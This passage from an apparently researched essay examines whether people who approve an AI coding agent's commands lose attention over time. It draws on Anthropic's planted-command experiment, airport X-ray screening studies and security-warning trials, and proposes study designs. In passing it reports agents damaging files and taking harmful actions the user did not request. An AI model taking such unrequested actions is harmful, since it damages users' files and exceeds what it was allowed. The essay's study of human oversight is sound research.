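Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the group that had seen 50 or more prompts, but if it was 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from about 2% to 11%, well below 17%. The later commands also don't seem to have been harder to recognise, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. Some commands that are hard for a person to recognise may be easy for a classifier, but what people and the classifier find hard overlaps somewhat, since testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and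 only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed.

Even if individual testers did become less careful, they may have been getting tired. They had also seen evidence that dangerous prompts were rare. A tester who starts out expecting one prompt in 10 to be dangerous, and gives that guess as much weight as 10 observed prompts, should expect about one in 60 after seeing 50 safe prompts. Reading less closely would then be at least partly a reasonable adjustment to the lower risk. Experimenters could separate tiredness from repetition by giving some testers 20 prompts an hour and others 80, and planting the command after the same amount of time. They could control for what testers learn by telling everyone the true rate of dangerous commands at the start.

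The decline within sessions doesn't explain most of the misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would still have missed 83%, compared with the 86.4% they did miss. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts in their everyday work. They may also have seen little point in checking, because the projects weren't theirs and none of their own files were at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

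Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. The difference could matter because, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), technical users can judge the raw command text that Claude Code shows by default, but other people typically can't. Even developers can struggle. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

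People do let harmful actions through in their own work. Among real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures leave out the harmful actions that users stopped, so they don't give a detection rate. Users also chose their own mode, and may have done so to suit the work.

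### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for more than 20 years, so their records can show changes that a single session can't. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting errors to Broadbent, who discussed artificial signals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

The airport system, threat image projection, adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat to the images of a random 1% to 4% of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* explains that a message also appears when the screener misses a fictional threat. After finding a fictional threat, the screener inspects the bag's image again with that threat removed, in case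 the bag also contains a real one.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, used this system in a four-month field study. They randomly assigned screeners to work at the X-ray screen for up to 60 minutes at a time or for the usual 20, and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Both groups found about 86% of the fictional threats. The researchers estimated the effects of days since the study began and minutes into the session separately. Over the months, detection rose slightly in the 60-minute group and did not clearly change in the 20-minute group.

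Screeners therefore showed no sign of a slow decline. But they had about three years of experience on average, so any decline in their first months on the job would have happened before the study began.

Within sessions, detection fell only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez (2016). Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed stable at slower rates. A screener who inspects 5 images a minute has seen 150 after half an hour, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the fall. In the four-month study, screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort under pressure.

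That study may understate the decline within sessions, because screeners in the 60-minute group could stop when they felt tired. The data from the last minutes of long sessions would then come mostly from screeners who still felt alert.

A much larger study did find a small decline at ordinary session lengths. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 fictional threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years. By a rough calculation from their model, being one standard deviation later in a session lowered detection by about 0.3 percentage points. Screeners differed from one another far more than that. One who was a standard deviation below average would find about 80% of the threats, and one who was a standard deviation above average would find about 92%. If Anthropic's testers differed as much,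 even a modest change in which testers remained after 50 prompts could outweigh a decline as small as the screeners'.

Airport screeners are trained for the job, get feedback on every fictional threat and may have to take extra training if they miss too many. As far as Anthropic's description shows, none of this applied to its testers. The airport studies suggest that people can keep detecting rare threats for months with this training and feedback, but don't show how well they would do without it.

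### Detection that rises for the wrong reasons

The longest airport series, reported in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Average detection rose from below 90% to above 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or the airport may have selected better ones. They may also have learned to recognize the fictional threats. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. At the average rate of 345 fictional threats every six months, a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each object roughly five times.

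Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from familiarity, but they had results from covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in these tests, so the detection rate for fictional threats measures something useful. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, so that rate overstates how well they would detect real threats.

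Fakes can also be recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for such oddities instead of threats.

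The average effect seems small. In a follow-up with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that the airport's miss rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.7% if no threat looked visibly out of line with the objects around it. A measured trend could still be badly wrong if people get better at recognising fakes. Suppose a third of the planted threats look fake, and screeners at first find 80% of all threats. Some years later, they find every threat that looks fake but only 70% of the realistic ones. Their measured detection rate is still 80%, although they now miss 30% of real threats instead of 20%.

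Planting also changes how often people encounter a threat. Airports do this deliberately to counter the prevalence effect, in which people miss more threats when threats are rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulated video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found that the frequency of threats shifted screeners' criterion for judging something a threat. A series with many planted errors therefore measures attention that the planting helps to maintain. Anthropic planted a single command per session, which largely avoids this problem but prevents any comparison within a person.

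### A planted series for people who oversee agents

To measure change in individuals, a company would have to plant several commands per person, spread from their first days with the agent to their later months. At the airport, screeners needed about 100 fictional threats each before their scores reached a reliability of 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of $k$ planted errors from that of one:

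$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Working backwards from 0.7 gives a reliability of about 0.19 with 10 planted errors and 0.02 with one. An average over many people can be precise with far fewer planted errors per person, but the company couldn't tell which people had changed.

The software should plant commands at random prompt numbers instead of random times, so that fast and slow approvers meet them after the same number of prompts on average. The commands should vary, because anyone who has caught one fake deletion will recognise the next. If each command appears equally often early and late across the group, harder late commands won't be mistaken for a decline in oversight. The company could add harmless commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a temporary folder, to measure false alarms.

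Showing each person enough planted commands conflicts with keeping them realistically rare. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, with one planted command in every 200, would need about ten months to see 100 of them. Even at that rate, if truly dangerous commands came once in 10,000 prompts, the planting would make apparently dangerous commands about 50 times as common. The company could randomly give some people one planted command in 200 prompts and others one in 2,000 to measure how much frequency matters. Revealing each fake immediately, as airports do, teaches people to look out for the next one, so a study of unaided habituation should delay the feedback.

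Removing planted errors safely takes more care at work than in a test environment. If a developer approves a fake command to delete a database, the software can run the original harmless command instead, as in Anthropic's experiment. But the developer may then believe the database is gone, so the software would have to correct that belief before they act on it. If the developer blocks the fake command, the agent has to ask again for permission to run the original.

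The company also has to keep every result, including those from people who later stop using the agent. In 2016, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that in each year it examined, individual airports had failed to send their threat-projection results to the national database because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. If the missing results come mainly from places or people with poor detection, the remaining results will overstate detection, even though every planted error is known.

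## Security warnings shown repeatedly under random assignment

Planted errors can show that people catch fewer errors than they used to, but not that repetition is the reason. The best evidence on repetition comes from research on security warnings, which tell users that a website or app may be unsafe. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people's responses to such warnings over days and weeks, and randomly varied whether the warnings always looked the same. They ran two experiments, one on attention in a brain scanner and one on decisions in everyday life.

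### How habituation differs from calibration and tiredness

Habituation has recognisable characteristics. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, lists nine that Thompson and Spencer described in a 1966 paper and Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009. The table uses three of the nine, plus specificity, and adds what the rival explanations would predict for someone who approves an agent's prompts.

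| Mark | Habituation | Calibration | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | Attention falls with each prompt, fastest at first | Attention falls only if the prompts suggest that the risk is low | Attention falls with time worked, even if every prompt is new |
| Recovery after a pause | Partial recovery | No recovery, unless the pause makes the person less sure of the agent | Recovery with rest |
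| Response to the old prompt after a novel event | Attention returns at once | No change, unless the event says something about the risk | Little change, because only rest helps |
| Specificity | Attention stays higher for prompts that look different | Attention depends on the risk, not on the look | Attention falls for all prompts alike |

The fast early drop is useful because it is a curve. Okubo showed that data on several cohorts can identify a curve in the effect of tenure, but not a linear trend.

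The third mark, dishabituation, is a renewed response to the old prompt after a novel event. If a fire alarm interrupts someone who has stopped reading prompts, she should read the next ordinary prompt more carefully. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit*, which covers worms that stop recoiling from taps on their dish, uses this mark to distinguish habituation from fatigue.

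Habituation is only partly specific to the repeated stimulus. Thompson and Spencer's list of its characteristics also includes generalisation, the spread of habituation to other stimuli. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this carryover.

The distinction between habituation and calibration can also be unclear. *Habituation as optimal filtering* treats habituation as a sensible way to ignore harmless events. The plant *Mimosa*, for example, closes its leaflets when something touches them but reopens them during steady rain. On this view, habituation is a crude kind of calibration. Still, habituation depends on how familiar a prompt looks, whereas calibration should depend on what the prompt would allow.

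### Five days in a brain scanner

For the first experiment, Vance and colleagues recruited 16 people at a US university, but a scanner fault reduced the sample to 15. These participants, aged 19 to 29, each spent about half an hour in an MRI scanner at the same time each day for five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

For each participant, the researchers randomly chose 20 of 40 security warnings to be "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed through an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The other 20 always looked the same. The four variations had held attention best among a wider range of designs that Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) tested on 25 people in *From Warning to Wallpaper*. Every warning appeared four times a day for three seconds each time, in random order among 100 images of ordinary software. Participants rated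 how severe the content of each image was.

The average number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and more than half of that drop came by the second day. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repetition for warnings that stayed the same and by 0.20 for those whose appearance changed. Over the whole week, they fell by 0.115 and 0.091 per showing, respectively. Changing the appearance therefore slowed the decline by about a third within a day and a fifth across days.

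Attention partly recovered overnight, by an average of 0.37 fixations, about half of the 0.76 that people lost over the four showings on a typical day. In the brain scans, visual areas also responded less with each repetition within a day, and some of that response returned by the next morning. Recovery was no stronger for the changing warnings, contrary to what Vance and colleagues had predicted.

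Tiredness could explain part of the overall decline, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of warning, because each person saw both kinds mixed together. The researchers included 20 new software images a day to measure tiredness separately, but their eye-tracking tests used only the warnings. The tests cover 11,976 viewings, and the warnings alone would give 12,000 (15 people seeing 160 a day for five days).

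The advantage of changing warnings was also less clear when measured by total fixation time. The published test statistics imply two-sided p-values of about 0.09 within a day and 0.07 across days, so that result, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

Participants rated 99.8% of the images, so a log of their button presses would have shown full engagement all week, even though they looked at the images less and less.

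### Three weeks in an app store

The second experiment measured decisions. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told the student participants that it had nothing to do with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps, and participants had to install three on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

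Participants had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The store assigned permissions at random, except that at least one of the first three apps a person chose each day requested a forbidden one. After that, each app had a 50% chance of requesting one.

When a participant created an account, the store randomly assigned them to warnings that always looked the same or to warnings whose design changed. The second group saw 16 designs over the three weeks, half of them animated. The analysis covers 102 people, who saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.7 per person each weekday. Of those warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission.

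| Warnings | People | Forbidden permissions rejected at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same appearance | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

The 95% confidence interval for the final 21-point difference runs from about 6 to 36 points, by a rough calculation from the published test statistic. The effect is clearer in a model of all the decisions. Each further warning lowered the odds of a correct rejection by 2.7% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. Over 71 warnings, the average number per person, the odds would fall to 15% of their starting value in the first group and 43% in the second.

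Decisions also seemed to recover after a break of a day or more, when the odds of a correct rejection were 2.2 times as high. The 95% interval for that ratio (0.98 to 4.9) just includes 1, which would mean no recovery. Vance and colleagues report the result as significant, apparently using a one-sided test.

### What the difference between the groups isolates

The fall from 87% to 55% could have causes other than habituation. No app harmed anyone, so participants may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues raise this "crying wolf" explanation. Participants may also have grown bored with the study or busier with coursework.

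Random assignment controls for these explanations because they apply equally to both groups. The apps were equally risky in both groups, and the dates were the same. The workload was nearly the same, although people who rejected more apps had to look at more warnings before they found three to install.

Let $h$ be the fall due to habituation, $o$ the fall due to everything else, and $q$ the share of habituation that a changing appearance prevents. If the effects simply add up, then in percentage points

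$$h + o = 32, \qquad (1-q)h + o = 11, \qquad \text{so} \quad qh = 21$$

Habituation accounts for at least 21 points of the fall, as long as a changing appearance helps only by preventing habituation. It accounts for exactly 21 if the changing appearance prevents all habituation, which leaves 11 points to other causes, and for nearly the whole fall if the changing appearance prevents only two-thirds of it.

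Dropout is a possible problem because 32 of the 134 participants left early, and Vance and colleagues don't say how many left each group. If both groups started with 67 people, for example, 12 might have left the first and 20 the second, perhaps because the animations annoyed people in the second group. If the eight extra leavers would have accepted every forbidden permission by the end, including them would lower the second group's final figure from 76% to 65%, still 10 points above the first group's.

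### Novelty, habit and correct decisions

A more serious objection is that the new designs may have attracted attention for reasons other than novelty. A red or flashing warning is hard to ignore, and an animation can delay a quick tap. Both groups started at 87%, which suggests that the designs had no large advantage at first. But everyone may have read carefully on the first day, in which case a striking design would help only once people became less careful. A third group that always saw the same animated warning would settle this. If its performance fell as much as the plain-warning group's, the benefit would come from changing the design and not from the animation.

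Changing a warning's appearance could also interrupt a habit, which Vance and colleagues distinguish from habituation in their supplement. A habit is an automatic response to a familiar cue, such as tapping "Accept" whenever a certain box appears. Habituation happens earlier, when the person stops noticing the box. A new design could disrupt either, and the app store recorded only the final tap, which doesn't show which one changed.

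People can also pay attention to a warning and still make the wrong decision. The scanner study measured attention but no real decisions, and the app-store study measured decisions but not attention. Because the two studies used different people and different warnings, they can't show whether the people whose attention held up also decided well.

The published results also cover only the forbidden permissions. If the changing designs made people more suspicious of every app, they would have rejected safe apps more often too, and their sensitivity, $d'$, might have been no better than the other group's. It should be possible to check this in the store's records, because about 63% of the warnings listed only safe permissions.

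### Experiments with agent users

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the look or frequency of an AI agent's prompts over several days. The closest studies lasted a single session or had no randomised comparison.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. In another, a model let eight harmless actions through and participants decided on the other ten. Both groups saw prompts for all seven excessive actions. The group with 18 prompts approved 40% of them, and the group with 10 approved 46%.

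If extra prompts wore people down, the group that saw 18 should have approved more. But the difference could easily be due to chance, people in the other group may have relied on the model's screening, and a session took only about 11 minutes. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached a prompt. However, these participants saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment.

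Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied how prompts presented information to 80 volunteers. Two of the four designs contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier steps in order and the other stated the combined effect of those steps and the proposed action. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the list and 29 of 120 with the combined statement. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the combined statement, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Each person saw one design for 12 decisions, so the study tests how understandable a prompt is, not whether people tire of seeing it.

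*When Should Users Check?* (2025) considered how often users check, using a single confirmation at the end of the task as its baseline. This comparison varies both the number of checks and the amount of work a person inspects at each one.

The longest of these studies concerned chatbots, not agents. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 people used a browser tool that detected problems such as possible falsehoods or flattery. The tool recorded problems silently for a week, then displayed warnings the next week, when participants saw about 24 distinct warnings on average. Everybody had the silent week first, so the study can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of time. Participants could earn up to $40 for rating 25 warnings, which probably kept them reading.

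Short experiments may still be informative. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on a five-day scanner study, concluded that single-session studies are valid substitutes for longer ones. But an experiment with only a dozen prompts leaves little room for habituation. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) also reports that habituation can be specific to the place where it developed. A developer who no longer reads prompts in her own editor might read them again in a laboratory, and the study would then miss her habituation.

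### From app permissions to agent prompts

Part of the app-store result should carry over to agents because the prompts are similar. The app-store warnings showed different permissions in the same box. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that most agent prompts show a different command in the same one-line format.

However, the students only had to recognise four phrases they had learned in advance. Someone overseeing an agent has to work out what an unfamiliar command would do, and a flashing border doesn't help with that. Varying the appearance of prompts might therefore make people look at them for longer without catching many more errors.

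The number of prompts differs too. The students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of these listed a forbidden permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some agent users would have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Nearly all of those are presumably harmless. People habituate faster to a more frequent stimulus, so agent users' attention could fall sooner than the students' did in the app store. At that rate, each of 16 designs would also appear many times a day and might soon stop looking new.

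Companies could instead vary the number of prompts, but unlike changing only a prompt's look, this often changes the risk as well. Anthropic has reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox cuts prompts by 84%. The sandbox also limits the damage a bad command can do, so users would have a good reason to read the remaining prompts less carefully.

Agents add a further difficulty because users find out about their mistakes, but mostly only the ones they catch. If people shown changing prompts catch more errors, they will also see more reason to keep checking. The difference between the groups would then start with habituation and grow through calibration, even with random assignment. This was hardly a problem in the app store, because nobody saw an app do any harm.

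For the same reason, an agent's own failures aren't a clean test of dishabituation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, although they did much better on the task immediately after the failure. That brief improvement could be restored attention, but a failure is also evidence that the agent is unreliable. A better test would use a startling event unrelated to the agent, such as a full-screen notice about a fire drill, and then measure how carefully people read the next ordinary prompt.

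Researchers could combine planted commands with prompts whose appearance changes. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of planted commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If changing the appearance reversed half of that drop, raising the later rate to 11%, an experiment would need about 320 people in each group who had reached 50 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

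## What each design can identify

Vance and colleagues could attribute part of the decline in their app store study to repetition because they randomly assigned some participants to see warnings that kept changing. Few other studies used such random assignment. The table lists what varied in the main studies, what the researchers measured, and which explanations other than habituation remain.

| Study | What varied | What researchers measured | Rival explanations that remain |
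|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GitHub reviewers | Reviews done, along with date, agent and tasks | Approvals and comments | Better agents, easier tasks, order of reviews within a thread |
| Liu and colleagues, store managers | Time since the AI system arrived | Decisions to delegate | Lasting differences between managers, learning about the system |
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | Sessions completed, and who was still there | Auto-approval and interruptions | Light users dropping out, longer turns |
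| Anthropic, its own staff | Date | Interventions per session | Better agent, changed tasks |
| METR, developers | AI allowed or not, by lottery | Time per task | Withheld tasks (and no measure of oversight) |
| Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists | Before or after AI arrived | Patients with growths found without AI | Different patients, a few unusual doctors |
| Murad and colleagues, physicians | Reminders in the past 90 days | Responses to one alert | Workload, date |
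| Anthropic, paid testers | Prompts seen before a planted command | Planted commands blocked | Tiredness, faster testers, learning that prompts are safe |
| Buser and colleagues, airport screeners | Session length by lottery, and days | Fictional threats found | Habituation before the study began, familiar images |
| Vance and colleagues, app-store users | Appearance of warnings, by lottery | Forbidden permissions rejected | Striking designs, interrupted habits, dropout |

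More data would not remove entries from the last column. With 400 reviewers, Yu and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 3.5 percentage points. (The paper gives 2.1, but its own effect size and standard deviation imply 3.5.) That was enough to establish that approval rose. Another 4,000 reviewers would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the reviewers or the agents had changed.

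### Assigning the work by lottery

If reviewers choose their own work, a change in what they approve may reflect only a change in what they pick. Assigning work at random removes that possibility. For example, software could give the same agent-written pull request to one newcomer and one veteran, each chosen at random from their group. An average difference between newcomers' and veterans' verdicts then can't come from the code, the agent's version or the date.

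A difference between more and less experienced reviewers could still come from the kind of person who started early, because nobody randomised experience. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many agent pull requests. A company could turn this into an experiment by randomly giving some reviewers four agent pull requests a week and others one, using human-written code to keep total workloads similar. After six months, the first group will have reviewed about 104 each and the second about 26. If both groups then review code with the same planted errors, a difference in detection is an effect of the extra agent reviews.

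The lottery design assumes that people review the pull requests they are assigned. In practice, they will swap assignments or leave the hard ones for somebody else. Researchers should compare reviewers by the number of pull requests the lottery assigned them, even if they did not review them all. Random assignment also sends code to people who don't know it well, which is a real drawback for the project.

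### Different numbers of prompts, then the same number

For permission prompts, the equivalent experiment randomises how many prompts people see. But that also changes how busy they are, so it doesn't separate repetition from workload.

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang had a similar problem when they studied "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore search advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), they found it "basically impossible" to use modelling to adjust for changes such as seasons and system updates, so they changed the design. They showed two random groups different advertisements for months, then gave both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned earlier.

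The same design would work for prompts. One group gets 100 a day and another gets 5, and after two months everyone gets 25. From then on, the groups differ only in their history.

The drawback is that researchers see nothing until the end. Hohnhold and colleagues dealt with this by giving the new treatment to a newly drawn random group each day, for that day only. In a study of prompts, a few people from the group that gets 5 a day would get 100 for one day, and researchers would compare them with people who had been getting 100 for weeks. But the people switched for the day would notice the sudden increase, which could itself make them more or less careful.

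The method isolates what people learned, but that includes calibration as well as habituation. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked drove ads blindness. That looks more like a sensible response to bad advertisements than like habituation. People who see 100 prompts a day also get 20 times as much evidence about the agent as people who see 5. To separate calibration from habituation, researchers would have to tell both groups the agent's error rate, and both groups would have to believe it.

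### Randomising every prompt

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person many times. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes one for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly decided whether to suggest some activity, and the researchers counted the person's steps over the next hour. Each participant was randomised up to 210 times.

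Such trials can be small because people serve as their own comparison. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available for only half of the suggestions. If they were available for 70%, 33 participants would be enough.

For an agent, the software could randomly show each prompt in its usual form or with a new look, and record how long the person reads it:

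$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + f(n_{ij}) + (\beta_0 + \beta_1 n_{ij})\,A_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s reading time for prompt $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of earlier prompts, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the prompt has a new look and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_i$ is the person's usual reading time, and $f$ captures changes that affect both kinds of prompt, such as growing trust in the agent. $\beta_0$ is how much longer people read prompts with a new look at the start, and $\beta_1$ is how much that difference grows with each prompt. Suppose people read both kinds for 3 seconds at first, but after 500 prompts they read the usual kind for 1 second and the new kind for 2. Improvement in the agent can't easily explain this gap, because the same agent produced both kinds.

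The main assumption is that one prompt's appearance doesn't affect how people read the next. It probably does, since a surprising prompt can make people pay attention again to the ordinary one that follows. Researchers could randomise whole days instead, but they would have far fewer comparisons.

Two other limits matter more for oversight. Exposure can't be undone, so repeated randomization can vary today's prompt but not how many prompts someone has already seen. Klasnja and colleagues also warn that the design doesn't suit very rare events. Dangerous commands are rare, so the trial would measure how long people read rather than whether they catch those commands.

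Availability can also change during the trial. HeartSteps sent no suggestions to people who were driving or had snoozed the app. A developer who turns off permission prompts drops out of every later randomization, so by the end the estimate covers only people who left prompts on.

### Keeping some people on the old version

Companies can hold the agent constant by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on one version while everyone else gets updates. Suppose both groups catch 60% of planted errors in January. By July, the group on the old version catches 50% and the updated group catches 40%. The updates account for 10 points of the updated group's drop, perhaps because people rightly checked a better agent less closely. The other 10 points come from something the groups share, which could be habituation, a busier season or growing skill at giving instructions.

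Freezing the agent's version rules out changes in the agent as an explanation for changes in oversight, but leaves the other rival explanations. It works best when researchers also randomize the number of prompts, because they can then compare heavy and light exposure to an unchanged agent.

Platforms such as Facebook provide a precedent on a much larger scale. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis and his co-researchers, describes how these platforms withhold all their experimental changes from a "holdout group" to measure the changes' combined long-term effect. The paper uses Facebook's holdout group to study the effects of advertising.

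Freezing an agent is harder than withholding advertisements. Developers will hear that their colleagues have a better model and may switch to a personal account or leave the study. The agent's error rate can also fall without an update if users learn to write better instructions or give it easier work. Researchers also have to freeze everything that affects the approval prompts, including any classifier that determines which actions need approval.

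### Random start dates

A company that can't give everyone an agent at once could assign start dates by lottery. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this design for software experiments at Microsoft. One random group gets a feature immediately, a second gets it later, and a third doesn't get it. Once the second group has the feature, the first two groups differ only in how long they have had it.

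Choosing start dates by lottery solves the problem of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three invented users for whom researchers could not separate tenure, date and start date. Large groups of early and late starters would be alike on average, so the start date would have no effect of its own. Researchers could then compare people with five months and one month of tenure on the same day, using the same agent.

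The design fails if people in the late group get the agent elsewhere while they wait, or if many early starters quit. Sadeghi and colleagues note that people with many days of exposure are probably a product's most loyal users. The design also measures everything that comes with tenure, including skill.

### Rollouts without a lottery

Companies schedule most rollouts for their own convenience. Researchers usually analyse them with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same dates. Suppose a team gets a new approval screen and goes from missing 20% of planted errors to missing 26%, while a team with the old screen goes from 16% to 18%. The estimated effect is 6 minus 2, or 4 percentage points. This assumes that, without the new screen, both teams would have changed by the same amount.

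When every team eventually gets the screen, a slow trend becomes ambiguous. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, show this with two simulated groups, and the following invented figures have the same structure. They give the percentage of planted errors that each team missed:

| Team | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New screen from March | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
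| New screen from May | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. The screen may have no effect, with misses rising by 2 points a month everywhere and the first team always 4 points worse. Or misses may depend only on when a team gets the screen, and not on the date or the team. In that case, they are 24% in the month the team gets it, 2 points higher for each month after and 2 points lower for each month before.

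As with tenure, a regression that gives each team and each date its own level can't choose between them. Let $\tau_h$ be the estimated effect $h$ months after the switch, with the month before the switch ($h=-1$) set to zero. Borusyak and colleagues prove that for any number $\kappa$, the path

$$\tau_h + \kappa\,(h+1)$$

fits the data equally well once the team and date levels adjust. Statistical software may hide the problem by dropping a team or date arbitrarily, and the trend it reports then depends on which one it dropped.

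The remedy is to assume that people don't respond to the screen before it arrives, which rules out the second account, in which the screen was already causing misses to rise before anyone had seen it. January and February then show how the teams change without the screen. In March and April the first team has the screen and the second doesn't yet, but the first team's misses rise no faster than the second's, so the screen has no effect in those months. From May onwards every team has the screen, so the data no longer show what would have happened without it.

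The comparison can generally identify effects only until the last group switches. Claude Code's new default reached the last plan about six weeks after the first, so comparing plans could identify at most the first six weeks of the default's effect. The assumption that nobody responded early is also doubtful in this case. Anthropic announced the change a week in advance and promised to notify Enterprise administrators before their turn, so some people may have switched early.

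Studies of agent oversight often can't use the months before a rollout as a comparison, because nobody approves an agent's commands before having an agent. A rollout is more useful for studying a change to an agent people already use, or an outcome that could be measured beforehand, such as how many bugs reviewers find in human-written code.

Another trap affects regressions that estimate one average effect for all the months after a switch. They use teams that have already switched as a comparison for teams that switch later. This goes wrong if the effect grows with time, as a slow loss of attention would. Take two teams observed for three months, one of which switches in the second month and the other in the third. If the screen raises misses by 4 points in its first month and 12 in its second, Borusyak and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of

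$$4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) - \tfrac{1}{2}(12) = 0$$

The regression estimates no effect even though the screen did harm in every month. The proposed alternative is to estimate team and date levels using only the months before each team switched, predict from those levels what would have happened without the switch, and subtract that prediction from the actual outcome.

### What ordinary records can support

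Without random assignment, the safest result is a description, such as "the same 400 people approved more agent code later in the study than earlier". That can be useful to a manager even if nobody knows the cause.

Researchers can also set bounds on the tenure effect. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, each user's approval rate rose by 2 points a month, which is the sum of the tenure and date effects. If we are confident that the date effect, which includes improvements in the agent and other changes over time, is between 0 and 3 points a month, then the tenure effect is between −1 and +2. That range includes zero, so the data don't establish that experience made anyone more lenient. If we could limit the date effect to at most 1 point a month, the tenure effect would have to be at least 1 point a month.

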